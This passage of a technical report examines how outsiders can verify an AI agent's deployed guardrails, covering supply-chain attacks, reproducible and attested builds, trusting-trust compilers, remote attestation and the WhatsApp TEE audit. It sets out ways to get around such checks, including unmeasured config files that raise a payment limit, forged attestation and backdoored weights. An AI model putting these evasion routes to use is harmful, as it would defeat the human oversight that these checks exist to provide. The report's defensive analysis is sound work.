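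Gurucul compared the malicious version with the previous one and found that the only change was about 15 lines added to a single file. Those lines downloaded and ran another program whenever an application loaded the package on Linux. If a booking agent had used the malicious version, its guardrail would presumably still have held large payments for approval while the malware ran beside it, with access to any credentials the application could read.

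### What would have caught the attack

Some early reports overstated how badly the failure reflected on SLSA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* repeated the security company StepSecurity's statement that the TanStack packages had valid provenance at Build L3, but SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2. L3 forbids one build from contaminating a cache that another build uses and requires signing secrets to stay out of reach of the build steps, and the TanStack attack depended on breaking both rules.

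A build service that followed these rules would have blocked this route. SLSA has an obvious interest in defending its highest level, but the rules were in its specification before the attack. The original workflow mistake would have remained, and SLSA acknowledges that attackers can use such mistakes for other purposes, such as stealing credentials. The episode also shows that levels are easy to overstate, since a specialist security company got the level of npm's provenance wrong. SLSA expects each verifier to keep its own list of build services and the level at which it trusts each one, and the travel company's customers can hardly expect to judge those levels better than a security company did.

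Reaching L3 also changes whom the verifier has to trust. On GitHub, a project can do this by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing its own. This shifts some of the opportunity to interfere with the build from the project's developers to whoever controls the shared workflow.

A stricter policy on the records would have achieved little. The releases would have passed a check for the expected repository, workflow and builder. They would probably have passed rules from the Source Track as well, since maintainers had merged ordinary changes before each release and the malicious code never entered the main branch.

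The outcome of the release runs was a better clue, because both runs failed, yet new packages appeared while they were in progress. SLSA says that an alert for this combination would have detected the attack within minutes, although standard tools for verifying provenance do not check whether a run succeeded. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about 20 minutes after publication. Its postmortem treats the failed tests as luck, because a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

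Independent rebuilding would have been stronger evidence, because someone who built the same source on separate machines would not have used the contaminated cache. If TanStack's builds were reproducible, comparing the clean copy with the published one would also have shown a difference. But rebuilding protects only people who wait for the comparison or install the rebuilder's copy. Anyone who installed an affected package in the first few minutes would still have run the malware.

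Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) shows that damage could spread to users of TanStack's npm packages. The company, which makes monitoring software, found that the incident had reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

### Model weights and lists of AI components

Developers can sign a model in much the same way as a program. SLSA defines an artifact as any fixed piece of data, which includes a file of weights. Large models usually consist of many files, so the signer computes a digest for each and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project works this way and can use Sigstore identities. If the travel company downloads an openly available model and somebody has replaced one of its files, the signature check will fail.

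A valid signature identifies who released those weights. It does not show what data the model was trained on, what instructions human raters followed, or whether someone slipped in examples that teach the model to obey a secret phrase. It also does not cover safety tests, but a tester can link a test to the signed model by publishing the digest of the tested weights.

A developer could also treat training as a build, with the training code and datasets as inputs and the weights as output. The provenance format would allow this, and a signed record would make it harder to change the account of training later. But the inputs would still be listed on a best-effort basis, so the record could omit a dataset. Rebuilding a large model would be a poor check because repeating the training would be expensive, and small differences in the order of calculations can change the resulting weights.

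Many companies also start from someone else's model and train it further. The travel company might record the digest of the original weights and have excellent provenance for its own additions. But an artifact's SLSA level does not cover its dependencies, so these records would give no assurance about how the original developer trained the model.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) serves a different purpose, which is to list the parts in a program. Common formats now have entries for models and datasets. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and its own guidelines to the food-handling rules that make the label credible. On 12 May, a company with accurate SBOMs could have searched them for guardrails-ai 0.10.1 and quickly learned whether it was affected.

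For the booking agent, the inventory might list the model, the guardrail, the rules file and the hotel-booking tool. It would not show that the hotel tool can charge a stored card without calling the guardrail, because that depends on how the parts connect. If the travel company uses a model through another company's API, it has no weights to hash, so the inventory can record only the model name that the provider supplies.

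### A released file and a hosted service

All these checks require a file that the booking agent's customers never receive. The travel company could publish L3 provenance for version 1.4, with valid signatures and accurate fields, while still running version 1.2 on its servers.

Closed source code is also harder to verify. A verifier can compare an open-source package's record with the project's public repository, but SLSA notes that commercial vendors usually have no such repository, so buyers must judge how trustworthy the vendor's claims are. It suggests that buyers prefer vendors with credible evidence, write SLSA requirements into contracts, or ask for certification by a trusted third-party auditor. The standard also defines a format for a signed summary, which lets a verifier examine the detailed records and publish only the conclusion. An auditor could use one to confirm that guardrail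 1.4 came from reviewed source without revealing the source to customers, but the customers would still not know whether the servers had loaded that guardrail.

Provenance is more useful to the company. Its servers can check each program's record before starting the program, and block it if it did not come from the approved repository and build service. That would stop an employee from running a hand-edited guardrail on a payment server, and it would catch many deployment mistakes. But the company writes the policy and can switch the check off, so a customer who doubts the company's word has little reason to rely on the check.

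## Matching published source code to the finished program

An auditor who doubts the travel company's build service can rebuild guardrail 1.4 on another machine and compare the digests of the two files. If they match, the original build added nothing to the program, unless both builds went wrong in the same way. This is stronger evidence than a signed record that the company built the guardrail from the reviewed source, because the auditor doesn't have to trust the signer. However, many builds give different output each time, and this check doesn't work for them.

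### Reproducible builds and pinned environments

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, adds that the software's authors or distributors decide which features of the environment have to be the same. They might specify the compiler version, for example, but not the model of computer. (A compiler is the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run.)

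Many companies settle for a pinned environment, which fixes the inputs to the build but not its output. Nix, a tool for building and installing software, does this with recipes that identify the exact source, libraries, compiler and build steps. Arko and Asad point out that the same pinned inputs can still produce different files if any of the tools behaves unpredictably. Pinning also doesn't show whether an intruder compromised the machine that ran the recipe.

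Suppose the travel company's build script writes the current time into the guardrail file so that engineers can tell releases apart. The auditor repeats the company's build two days later with the same commit, compiler and libraries. The two files differ only in their timestamps, which are "2026-11-24 10:06" in the company's file and "2026-11-26 15:31" in the auditor's. But their digests don't match, because the company's begins 4be07c19 and the auditor's begins c85a20f6.

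The auditor could use a comparison tool such as diffoscope to find the two dates, then decide that they are harmless. That is reasonable for one file, but it takes human judgement each time, which a customer's program can't replace by comparing digests. Levsen also warns that the unexplained differences may include backdoors.

A better fix is to keep the current time out of the build. Many build tools can take the date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH instead of the clock. The company can set it to the time of the commit, say 16:00 UTC on 23 November, which is 1795449600 in seconds from the start of 1970. Every build of that commit then contains the same date. The fix changes the digest, so the company has to release the guardrail again, but after that the auditor's digest should match.

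### Why builds vary, and how often they match

Timestamps are the most common cause of variation on Levsen's list, followed by build paths (the names of the folders where the build took place). *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) adds the order in which a computer happens to list files, the extra information that archive formats store, and memory that a program reads before writing anything to it.

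Other causes are harder to spot. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that finds and fixes these problems, reported in May on a package that recorded the version of the build machine's operating system kernel. The same report says that one rebuilding service had marked the search program grep as reproducible, but another could not reproduce it because the build downloads translations that change over time. If the guardrail's build fetched a list of currencies from the internet, a rebuild could stop matching the finished program when that list changed, even if the source stayed the same.

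Some differences between builds are deliberate. In April, Reproducible Builds discussed Rust programs that embed secret random bytes during the build to make a certain kind of attack harder. A project developer objected that this achieves little when a distributor sends the same finished program to everyone, since the bytes are then public. Digital signatures are a more serious obstacle to matching builds. Hugenroth and colleagues give the example of phone software that contains a signed component. Typical signature methods need an unpredictable number for each signature, and making that number predictable can expose the private key.

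Through persistent work, Debian, a free operating system assembled from tens of thousands of packages, has made most of them reproducible. Levsen reported in May 2026 that rebuilding had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in Debian's next release, forky, compared with 95.6% in the current release, trixie. In forky, the source code of 512 packages still failed to build or produced a mismatch. That month, Debian announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that it must ship reproducible packages. Its software now keeps new packages that fail the test out of the next release, along with existing packages that used to pass but no longer do. Debian (2026) still expects to grant some exceptions.

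These figures come from repeating Debian's build process and comparing the results with the files that Debian distributes. A separate service builds each package under different conditions to find hidden causes of variation. Reproducible Builds reports that 95.4% of forky's packages for the same PCs were reproducible in that test and 3.3% were not, while most of the rest failed to build. The second test is useful to developers, but only a comparison with the distributed files can reveal that somebody has compromised Debian's build machines.

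Someone also has to rebuild the program from the published source. Levsen counted five or six rebuilding services for Debian, and asked his audience whether they wanted to trust him alone. A customer who doesn't rebuild the program relies on at least one of these services being honest and noticing a mismatch. For guardrail 1.4, the only rebuilder may be an auditor whom the travel company pays.

The rebuilder must also start from the same source that the reviewers read. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, the attacker put a malicious file in the archive sent to the people who build packages, but not in the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt the program from that archive could have matched the distributed program exactly, with the backdoor in both copies.

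### When every rebuild shares a corrupted tool

Two honest auditors can rebuild the guardrail, get the same digest and still wrongly conclude that the program matches its source. Someone else built the compiler they used, and it could insert code that the source doesn't contain. The computer scientist Ken Thompson made this attack famous in a 1984 lecture, after building a prototype of it.

Thompson's attack starts with a malicious compiler that recognises the source code of its target, say the guardrail, and of the compiler itself. When it compiles the target, it inserts a backdoor. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it inserts the instructions for making both changes again. The attacker can then delete every trace from the compiler's source. Anyone who compiles that clean source with the corrupted compiler gets another corrupted compiler, however carefully they read the source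 first. This is known as a trusting-trust attack, after the title of Thompson's lecture.

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling checks a suspect compiler using a second compiler of independent origin. The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source with the independent compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, but its bytes will differ because two compilers rarely translate a program the same way. The tester therefore uses that result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler matches its source and its build is reproducible, this second result should be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. Hidden code in the suspect compiler would cause a mismatch, unless both compilers share it.

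Tools other than compilers can also carry the attack. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in July with a small utility that removes unneeded information from compiled programs (*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*). They worked on NixOS, an operating system built with Nix. Like other such systems, NixOS needs some ready-made programs, called the bootstrap seed, to begin building itself. The researchers altered one of the roughly twenty programs in the seed.

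The researchers left all source code and build recipes untouched. The altered utility processed almost every program in the system, including its own replacements, so each new copy inherited the hidden change. The researchers then built a complete graphical installer and ran 3,791 of its programs from the command line. All but one displayed a harmless message showing that they carried the change. The exception was Firefox, whose recipe skips the clean-up step. All packages built, and no functional test failed.

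The attacker in this experiment must get an altered file into the seed, which is difficult. Malka and colleagues also say that their method may not transfer directly to other systems, because these build themselves differently. They deliberately made the demonstration easy to notice, but a real attacker could keep the change dormant until it reached one chosen program.

Malka and colleagues argue that neither of the usual checks would detect the change, though they did not test this. A second auditor who rebuilds NixOS from the same seed uses the same altered utility, so the hidden change appears in both copies and the digests match. Diverse double-compiling replaces the compiler but keeps the utility that runs after it, so the change is present on both sides of the comparison and does not show up as a difference.

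A rebuild with an independently made copy of the utility should produce a mismatch, so the argument applies only when rebuilders share tools, which is normal practice. Debian's rebuilding service reads a file that lists the packages present at the original build and installs the same ones, because a different compiler version could change the output without any tampering. Rebuilders who want a match therefore have good reason to use the same tools, including any that are corrupted.

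The best defense is to make the seed small enough for people to inspect. Malka and colleagues point to GNU Guix, which has reduced its seed to a few hundred bytes. A program of that size builds a slightly more capable one from readable source, which builds another, and so on up to a modern compiler and its utilities. An attacker has very little room to hide a change in the seed, and everything above it is built from source that anyone can read.

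This still requires some trust, because the first step runs on a processor and usually on an existing operating system, and somebody has to read the source for the whole chain. But two groups that start from such seeds on unrelated machines and arrive at the same compiler have much better evidence than two groups that downloaded the same compiler.

### Builds that secure hardware signs

The travel company does not publish the guardrail's source, so its customers cannot rebuild it. Reproducible builds also take continuing work, since one new library can make the rebuilt program differ from the released one. For these situations, Hugenroth and colleagues designed attested builds, which run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

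For guardrail 1.4, a host machine would start a fresh TEE from a public image, a file that contains the operating system and build software. The hardware measures this image as it loads. Inside the TEE, a small recording program starts a sandbox, which downloads the source code and build instructions. Before any of the travel company's code runs, the recording program receives a digest of everything downloaded. It accepts this digest only once, so the build cannot replace it later.

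The build then runs in the sandbox, which reports the digest of the finished guardrail. The recording program has the hardware sign a statement containing the image's measurement and the digests of the source and the guardrail. A verifier checks the signature, compares the image's measurement with the expected one, and computes the guardrail file's digest to see whether it matches the one in the statement.

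The sandbox is necessary because build scripts can run any command. The TEE protects the recording program from the owner of the machine, but not from other code inside the same TEE, and the hardware's measurement covers only what loaded at startup. Without the sandbox, a malicious script could alter the source digest before the hardware signed it. A false digest for the finished file matters less because the verifier would notice that it doesn't match the file.

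In tests on Amazon's cloud, starting the TEE added about 42 seconds. Building eleven programs one after another took 1 hour 22 minutes in a sandbox on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes inside the TEE, an increase of 14%. With a more secure sandbox, the increase was 62%. The researchers built the Linux kernel and the large compiler Clang without changing their source, and they also built five Debian packages that were not reproducible at the time. Developers usually had to change fewer than ten lines of their build configuration.

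Kettle, the tool by Arko and Asad, keeps a more detailed record. Before the build, it computes digests of the source, the compiler and other build tools, and the list that fixes the version of every library. It combines them into a Merkle tree, a structure that hashes digests together in pairs until one remains, so a change to any input changes the final digest. The tree also lets a company prove that a particular library was part of the build without revealing the others, which may help if its software is confidential.

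After the build, Kettle adds the digests of the finished files and writes everything into a provenance record in SLSA's format. It then computes a digest of the whole record and passes it to the processor with a one-time number from whoever requested the build. The processor signs both, along with its measurement of the Kettle image. Kettle can also prove which image is running before a company sends it any source, so the travel company could build confidential code on a rented machine without showing it to the machine's owner.

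One weakness in the current design is that Kettle identifies source code partly by identifiers from Git, the system that stores it. These identifiers use SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have constructed two files with the same digest. An attacker might try to get a harmless version reviewed and a malicious version built under the same identifier. Kettle records two linked identifiers to make this harder, and Arko and Asad suggest hashing every source file with a newer function.

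The more serious weakness is that Kettle has no inner sandbox yet. Arko and Asad say it meets SLSA's L3, including the rule that build steps cannot reach the signing key. The key is out of reach inside the processor, but Kettle writes its record in the same virtual machine that runs the project's build scripts, so a script that took control of that machine might be able to get a false record signed. The claim to L3 therefore seems premature for projects whose build scripts the verifier does not trust. Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox. They give no timings for Kettle, so its overhead is hard to compare with the earlier system's.

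### The first trusted image

A signed measurement of the build image is useful only to a verifier who knows what the measurement should be. If the travel company supplied both the image and the reference value, the verifier would have to trust the company, which could supply a rigged image and its matching measurement. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) therefore requires the build software to be either publicly available or reproducible from public source.

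Hugenroth and colleagues recommended making the first image with a reproducible build that starts from as little existing code as possible, but left this step for later. Arko and Asad say Kettle now does this. They build each release with StageX, a set of reproducible build tools itself built from a minimal seed. A verifier can download Kettle's public source, rebuild the image, work out the measurement that the hardware should report, and compare it with the published value. If the two match, the verifier adds the value to a list of acceptable measurements. A verifier without time for this can use a third party's list, but must then trust that party.

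So an attested build needs only its build image to be reproducible, and that image is the same for every project. One careful group could check a Kettle release on behalf of thousands of companies whose own software is neither public nor reproducible. Meta also needs reproducible builds for the TEEs that WhatsApp uses. In *Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE*, Lilly (2026) describes a proof of concept for rebuilding the kernel that runs there, and argues that a reported measurement is meaningful only if outsiders can reproduce the expected value.

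Attested builds are also vulnerable to the trusting-trust problem. Imamura notes that a malicious build tool defeats the method even when the hardware has measured the tool correctly. If the company compiles the guardrail with a corrupted compiler, the signed record will contain that compiler's digest, and the verifier will have no reason to object. Once somebody discovers the corruption, anyone can use such records to search for every program built with that compiler.

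### Proofs without special hardware

Zero-knowledge compilation replaces the hardware's signature with a mathematical proof. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, ran a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that executes a program and produces a proof that it followed every instruction correctly. The verifier and the company first agree on a compiler. The proof then shows that this compiler turned source code with a specific digest into a specific output. The verifier doesn't have to trust a hardware maker, but must still trust the mathematics, the software that implements it, and the compiler.

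Producing and checking these proofs still takes a great deal of time and storage. For 200 randomly generated programs, the median time to compile a file and produce its proof was about 79 seconds, compared with 0.009 seconds for ordinary compilation. The slowest took over 16 minutes, and the largest proof was about 114 megabytes for a source file of 83 kilobytes. Checking a proof typically took 50 seconds.

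Checking the proof takes little computation, as Ron and Monperrus say, but only in comparison with producing it. An auditor who has the source and the agreed compiler could recompile these files thousands of times in those 50 seconds. The method makes more sense for long builds, or for customers who aren't allowed to see the source, but the experiments covered neither. The experiments used a small teaching compiler on single files, including 52 from two real cryptographic libraries, and produced an intermediate form of code that needs further steps to become a finished program.

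| Method | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Signed build record | The build service and its administrators | A policy on acceptable builders and repositories |
| Reproducible build | At least one rebuilder and their machine | Access to the source; identical output every time |
| Attested build | The hardware maker and the build image | A TEE; a reference value for the image |
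| Reproducible build in TEEs from several makers | At least one of the makers | Identical output every time; several kinds of hardware |
| Zero-knowledge compilation | The proof system and its software | Far more computing time |

With every method, the verifier also has to trust the compiler and other build tools. Hugenroth and colleagues proposed combining reproducible builds with hardware from several makers. If TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm all build identical copies of the guardrail, a dishonest maker cannot have altered it unless the others made the same change, and the verifier doesn't have to decide which maker to believe. But the copies will also match if all three TEEs use the same corrupted compiler.

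For the booking agent, an attested build currently looks like the most practical choice. An auditor could read the confidential source and sign a statement giving its digest, and the hardware's signature would link that digest to the released guardrail. Customers would see neither the source nor the program. They would still have to trust the auditor's reading, the hardware maker and the build tools, but no longer the travel company's build staff. Trusting the hardware carries some risk, because researchers have broken some secure hardware.

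### What counts as source for a model

These methods suit the guardrail because it is ordinary code, and someone who reads its source can see the 500-dollar comparison. Comparing digests is enough for the agent's system prompt and rules file, because the agent uses that text directly, without a build step.

Matching source to the finished program works poorly for model weights. Their nearest equivalent to source is the training data and code, and rebuilding the weights from these is impractical. Even if an auditor could rebuild them, reading the training data would not show how the model will respond to a customer, the way reading the guardrail's source shows when it will hold a payment. The same problems apply to guardrails that are themselves models, such as classifiers.

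Imamura's design treats model weights as a finished artifact with no build to verify. If the weights are public, anyone can compute their digest and use it as a reference value. A verifier can then confirm that a deployed model is the published one.

Steps that come after training are easier to match. The travel company might take a public model and convert its weights to a less precise format to save memory. The source is then the original weights and the conversion program, and the output is the smaller file. Conversion takes far less computing than training, and an auditor can usually repeat it exactly. Alternatively, the company can run it as an attested build. Conversion needs checking because safety results for the original model may not hold for the converted one, and a digest of the original would not match the file in use.

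A verifier can also match weights to test results. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could sign a benchmark score as well as a build's output. The travel company could load the converted model into a TEE with a fixed set of 1,000 booking requests, and have the hardware sign the score together with the digests of the weights and the test set. An outsider could then be fairly sure that this model achieved this score on this test. The company could still run many tests and publish only the best result, so whoever relies on the score should choose the test in advance.

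If the weights are secret, customers have to get the reference digest from the developer. Imamura observes that they can then confirm only that something with that digest is running. This is still useful if an independent tester has published the same digest, because customers then know that the test results apply to the model they are using.

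## How a server proves what software it has loaded

Matching guardrail 1.4 to its source does not show that the payment servers are running it. The customer still needs evidence for the third premise, that the answering service loaded the listed files with the stated settings. Remote attestation can supply this evidence because the server's processor signs a measurement of the software the server loads. It works well against a company that swaps the guardrail, but much less well against one that changes an unmeasured setting or attaches its own hardware to the server.

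### The parties to a check

Suppose the travel company runs its agent program and guardrail in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, and a confidential VM runs entirely inside a TEE. The server has an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs. The standard names for the parties come from *RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

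| Role | Task | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The VM with the guardrail, on its AMD processor |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence against a policy | The part of the customer's app that examines reports |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer, whose app sends a booking request or refuses to |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce sound evidence | AMD |
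| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The travel company, or an auditor who rebuilt the VM's files |

One party can hold several roles. If the travel company wrote the app and also supplied the reference value, the customer is relying on the company to check itself. An auditor can supply the reference value instead. The app is harder to replace, but outsiders can get a copy and examine how it works, so they are more likely to notice a missing check in the app than a swapped guardrail on a server.

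### From start-up to an encrypted connection

Meta's Private Processing service summarises WhatsApp messages and performs other AI tasks inside TEEs so that Meta cannot read the messages. It protects privacy and is not a safety guardrail, but WhatsApp, like the customer, has to check whether the server has loaded the approved software. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes each step on AMD hardware, and the booking agent could use the same steps.

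Before the VM runs, the hypervisor, the host program that manages virtual machines, loads the first files into memory. A security processor inside the AMD chip then computes a digest of their contents and layout, which AMD calls the launch digest. In Meta's system, it covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small set of start-up files. The main file system, where the guardrail would be, loads later, after the start-up files check it against an expected digest they contain. If someone alters the guardrail, the file system no longer matches and start-up fails. If they also edit the expected digest, the launch digest changes, so the launch digest indirectly covers the main file system too.

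Next, the VM requests a report from the security processor. The report contains the launch digest, the version numbers of the chip's firmware, some security settings, and a field that the VM can fill with its own data. One setting controls whether the host may debug the VM, which would expose the VM's memory. The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip and from the firmware versions, so a chip with old firmware cannot produce the key for a newer version.

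WhatsApp doesn't have this chip's key in advance, so it checks a chain of certificates that starts from AMD's root key, which is built into the app. The root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the key of this chip at this firmware version. If all the signatures are valid, a genuine AMD chip signed the report, unless somebody has stolen the chip's key.

The app then compares the launch digest with its reference value. Suppose an auditor rebuilt the VM's files and published a measurement beginning 7d20e6b1. Any other value should make the app refuse the connection, and so should old firmware or a VM that allows debugging. (WhatsApp does not keep a fixed list of measurements, but asks for proof that the measurement is in a public log.)

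A genuine report can still be out of date. The travel company could save a report on Monday, when guardrail 1.4 was running, and send it to customers on Tuesday from a server with no guardrail. To prevent this, the app chooses a new random number, called a nonce, for each connection. It rejects any report that does not include that number.

The company could also keep one server running the claimed software, forward every customer's nonce to it, and return its fresh report while a different machine handles the bookings. Tying the report to the encrypted connection prevents this. The VM generates a key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory, and puts two digests in the report's free field, one of the public key and one of the data that includes the nonce. The app recomputes both digests from the public key it received and the nonce it chose. If they match, only the VM that produced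 the report can decrypt what the app sends, so a machine in the middle can pass messages along but cannot read or answer them.

### Intel, Amazon and Nvidia

Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP is TDX. The steps are much the same, but the certificates lead back to Intel, and the customer may also rely on Intel to check the evidence. Cohere, which hosts language models for businesses, supports both kinds of chip, and its *Remote Attestation* describes a different procedure for each. On AMD hardware, a program on the customer's side sends the nonce and examines the report itself. This is the IETF's background-check model, because the relying party obtains the evidence and has its own verifier examine it. On Intel hardware, the VM sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, an Intel service, and receives a signed token valid for a few minutes. The customer's program then checks the token. The IETF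 calls this the passport model.

The passport model is convenient because one token can satisfy many customers. In Cohere's version, however, Intel both makes the chip and checks its report. Intel offers evidence that its checking service runs unmodified code, but that evidence comes from Intel's own secure hardware, so it would not reassure someone who distrusts Intel. TDX does not require this arrangement, since a customer can check the chip's report without Intel's service.

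AWS Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs that Amazon's cloud offers, require the customer to trust the host. Imamura points out that they rely on the hypervisor for isolation, whereas SEV-SNP and TDX treat the hypervisor as a possible attacker. Amazon supplies the hypervisor and signs the reports. This may be acceptable to the travel company's customers, because Amazon has little to gain from secretly raising a spending limit at a travel agency. The same report would be much weaker evidence for a claim that Amazon made about its own agent.

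Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which the CPU's launch digest does not cover. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs therefore measure their own firmware at start-up and sign a separate report. In Meta's system, the VM checks Nvidia's signature, compares the measurements with values that Nvidia publishes, and shuts down if anything differs. Otherwise, it opens an encrypted channel to the GPU. The customer's app relies on the measured code in the VM to check the GPU, rather than checking it directly.

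A guardrail that is itself a model needs a GPU, unlike one that only compares a price with a limit, and a device posing as that GPU could return "safe" for every input. Meta acknowledges that the generation of Nvidia GPUs it describes does not encrypt the GPU's own memory or the links between GPUs that share a model.

### The 500-dollar limit in an unmeasured file

Suppose the travel company keeps the limit outside the VM's measured files so it can change it without a new release. The host attaches a small disk at start-up, and the guardrail reads a file on that disk containing "limit = 500".

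An operator changes the file to "limit = 50000" and restarts the VM. The firmware, kernel and guardrail have not changed, so the launch digest still begins 7d20e6b1. AMD's signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the connection belongs to the right VM. The customer's app accepts the report, and the agent pays 640 dollars without asking anyone. The report is accurate, but it does not cover the limit, which is the number the customer cares about.

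The simplest fix is to put the limit in the measured files, but the company must then publish a new reference value whenever it changes the limit.

Imamura describes ways to keep the file separate and still measure it. SEV-SNP and TDX reports each have a field that the host sets when it launches the VM. The host can put the digest of the rules file there, and measured code inside the VM checks the file against this digest before using it. If an operator who wants the higher limit puts the digest of the 50,000-dollar file in the field, the customer's app finds the wrong value. If the operator puts the digest of the 500-dollar file there instead, the guardrail rejects the 50,000-dollar file.

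The guardrail could also compute the digest of the rules file it loaded and put the digest in the report's free field. This is sound as long as someone has read the guardrail's code and confirmed that it reports the correct digest.

For files that load later, some systems have a register that software can add to but not rewrite. If the register holds the value R and the next file has the digest h, the new value is H(R, h), the hash of the two together. The VM keeps a list of the files it loaded. A verifier repeats the calculation from the list and compares the result with the register's signed value. An operator who loads a second rules file cannot later hide it by removing it from the list, because the shortened list would give a different result. TDX has such registers built in. On AMD hardware, a protected layer of software inside the VM can provide them.

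Another repair, which requires no new measurements, would be to make the guardrail's code reject any limit above 500 dollars, so that the operator can lower the limit but not raise it. This would work even if the guardrail read the limit from a database before each payment, a case in which a digest from start-up would not help. It suits a simple maximum, but such a rule would be hard to write for a system prompt.

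All these repairs depend on knowing every input that can change how the guardrail behaves. Developers can easily miss some, as an audit of Meta's service found.

### The audit of WhatsApp's private AI service

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. Six consultants did so in February 2025, with full access to the source code and running machines. They assumed that the attackers might be Meta's own employees, which is also the right assumption for a customer who doubts a developer's claims. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them rated high severity.

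One of the eight closely resembles the booking example. The VM read a settings file from a disk that the host supplied, and no measurement covered that disk. By adding a line to the file, an employee could make the VM load any program with full privileges, and the VM would still produce valid reports. Meta now allows only a fixed set of settings, with values of at most 50 characters, which can only be letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores.

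This fix stops someone from slipping in a program, which was the danger for WhatsApp. But it checks only the form of the values and still does not measure them. If the travel company used the same fix, "50000" would pass just as "500" would.

Another, less obvious unmeasured input was the set of tables that the host gives a VM at start-up to describe the available hardware. These tables can contain small programs. The auditors wrote one that announced a fake device and used it to write to the VM's memory during start-up, and the launch digest did not change. Meta replaced the start-up firmware with a version that compares the tables with an expected digest, and the launch digest now covers that expected value.

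The app's checks had two other serious flaws. WhatsApp required up-to-date firmware, but it read the version number from the report, which the firmware fills in. An attacker who controlled old, vulnerable firmware could enter the latest version number. AMD's certificate for the chip's key contains the true version, and the app now checks that the version in the report matches it.

The app also sent no nonce, so a report could be reused. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that stealing a key from a TEE once, perhaps with equipment in a private workshop, is far easier than doing it for every connection. Without a nonce, a thief who succeeded once could run a fake server anywhere and present the stolen report to every user. Meta now puts a random number from each connection into the report.

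The remaining four of the eight issues included a missing check on the GPU's report and an app that would accept software recorded only in a test log. Meta fixed these two but only partly resolved the other two.

The first is that the app accepted any genuine AMD chip, including one Meta had never owned. Keys that researchers extracted from some AMD chips are available online, and the auditors found that AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips, valid for seven years. Meta now records its own machines and publishes digests of their chips' certificates. Outsiders can check this record for chips known to be compromised, but they cannot tell from it whether somebody tampered with a listed chip before Meta enrolled it.

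Second, outsiders could not rebuild the VM's files from public source. This could hide tampering, as in Hess and colleagues' example of an engineer who alters the start-up firmware so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte digest. The change is tiny and has no effect in normal tests, but finding a malicious file that matches 4 bytes takes only about four billion attempts. Meta has since automated its builds and published more of the source, but the files were still not fully reproducible at the end of the audit.

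Meta resolved 16 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. Those eight are of low or informational severity, and Meta gave reasons for leaving each one. One of them would still matter to the booking agent. When Meta computed a single digest for a folder of private files, such as prompts, it hashed the contents in order of file name but did not hash the names. Suppose the travel company did this with a folder containing two files, "archive", which holds 50000, and "limit", which holds 500. An operator could rename the first file "limit" and the second "old". The contents would stay in the same order, so the digest would still match, but the guardrail would now read a limit of 50,000 instead of 500. The audit's summary lists this flaw as resolved, but its detailed review of the fixes, which seems more reliable, lists it as unresolved and quotes Meta's reasons for leaving it.

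Trail of Bits concluded that these were mistakes in building and deploying the system, not basic flaws in TEEs, and that other companies are likely to repeat them. It is encouraging that Meta could fix most of them within a few months. But the likelihood of similar mistakes elsewhere suggests that customers should not put much weight on a company's statement that it "uses attestation" unless somebody independent has looked for unmeasured inputs. Few companies are likely to be examined as closely as Meta was.

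### When the company can open the machine

AMD and Intel designed these products for people who rent computers from a cloud provider. The hardware protects the renter from the provider's software, and the provider is supposed to keep the hardware physically secure. If the travel company owns its servers, the party with a reason to cheat also has physical access to them. The IETF notes that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so verifiers may want to trust only specific devices instead of every device a manufacturer has made.

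In 2025, two groups of researchers used three attacks to show how cheap it had become to attack a server's memory physically. Each group put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but in current server chips the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The chips also do not reliably detect when someone replaces encrypted data with an older copy. Earlier designs for personal computers had stronger protection but covered far less memory.

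| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Intel SGX memory; AMD SEV-SNP reports |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX reports; keys inside AMD SEV-SNP VMs; Nvidia GPU attestation |

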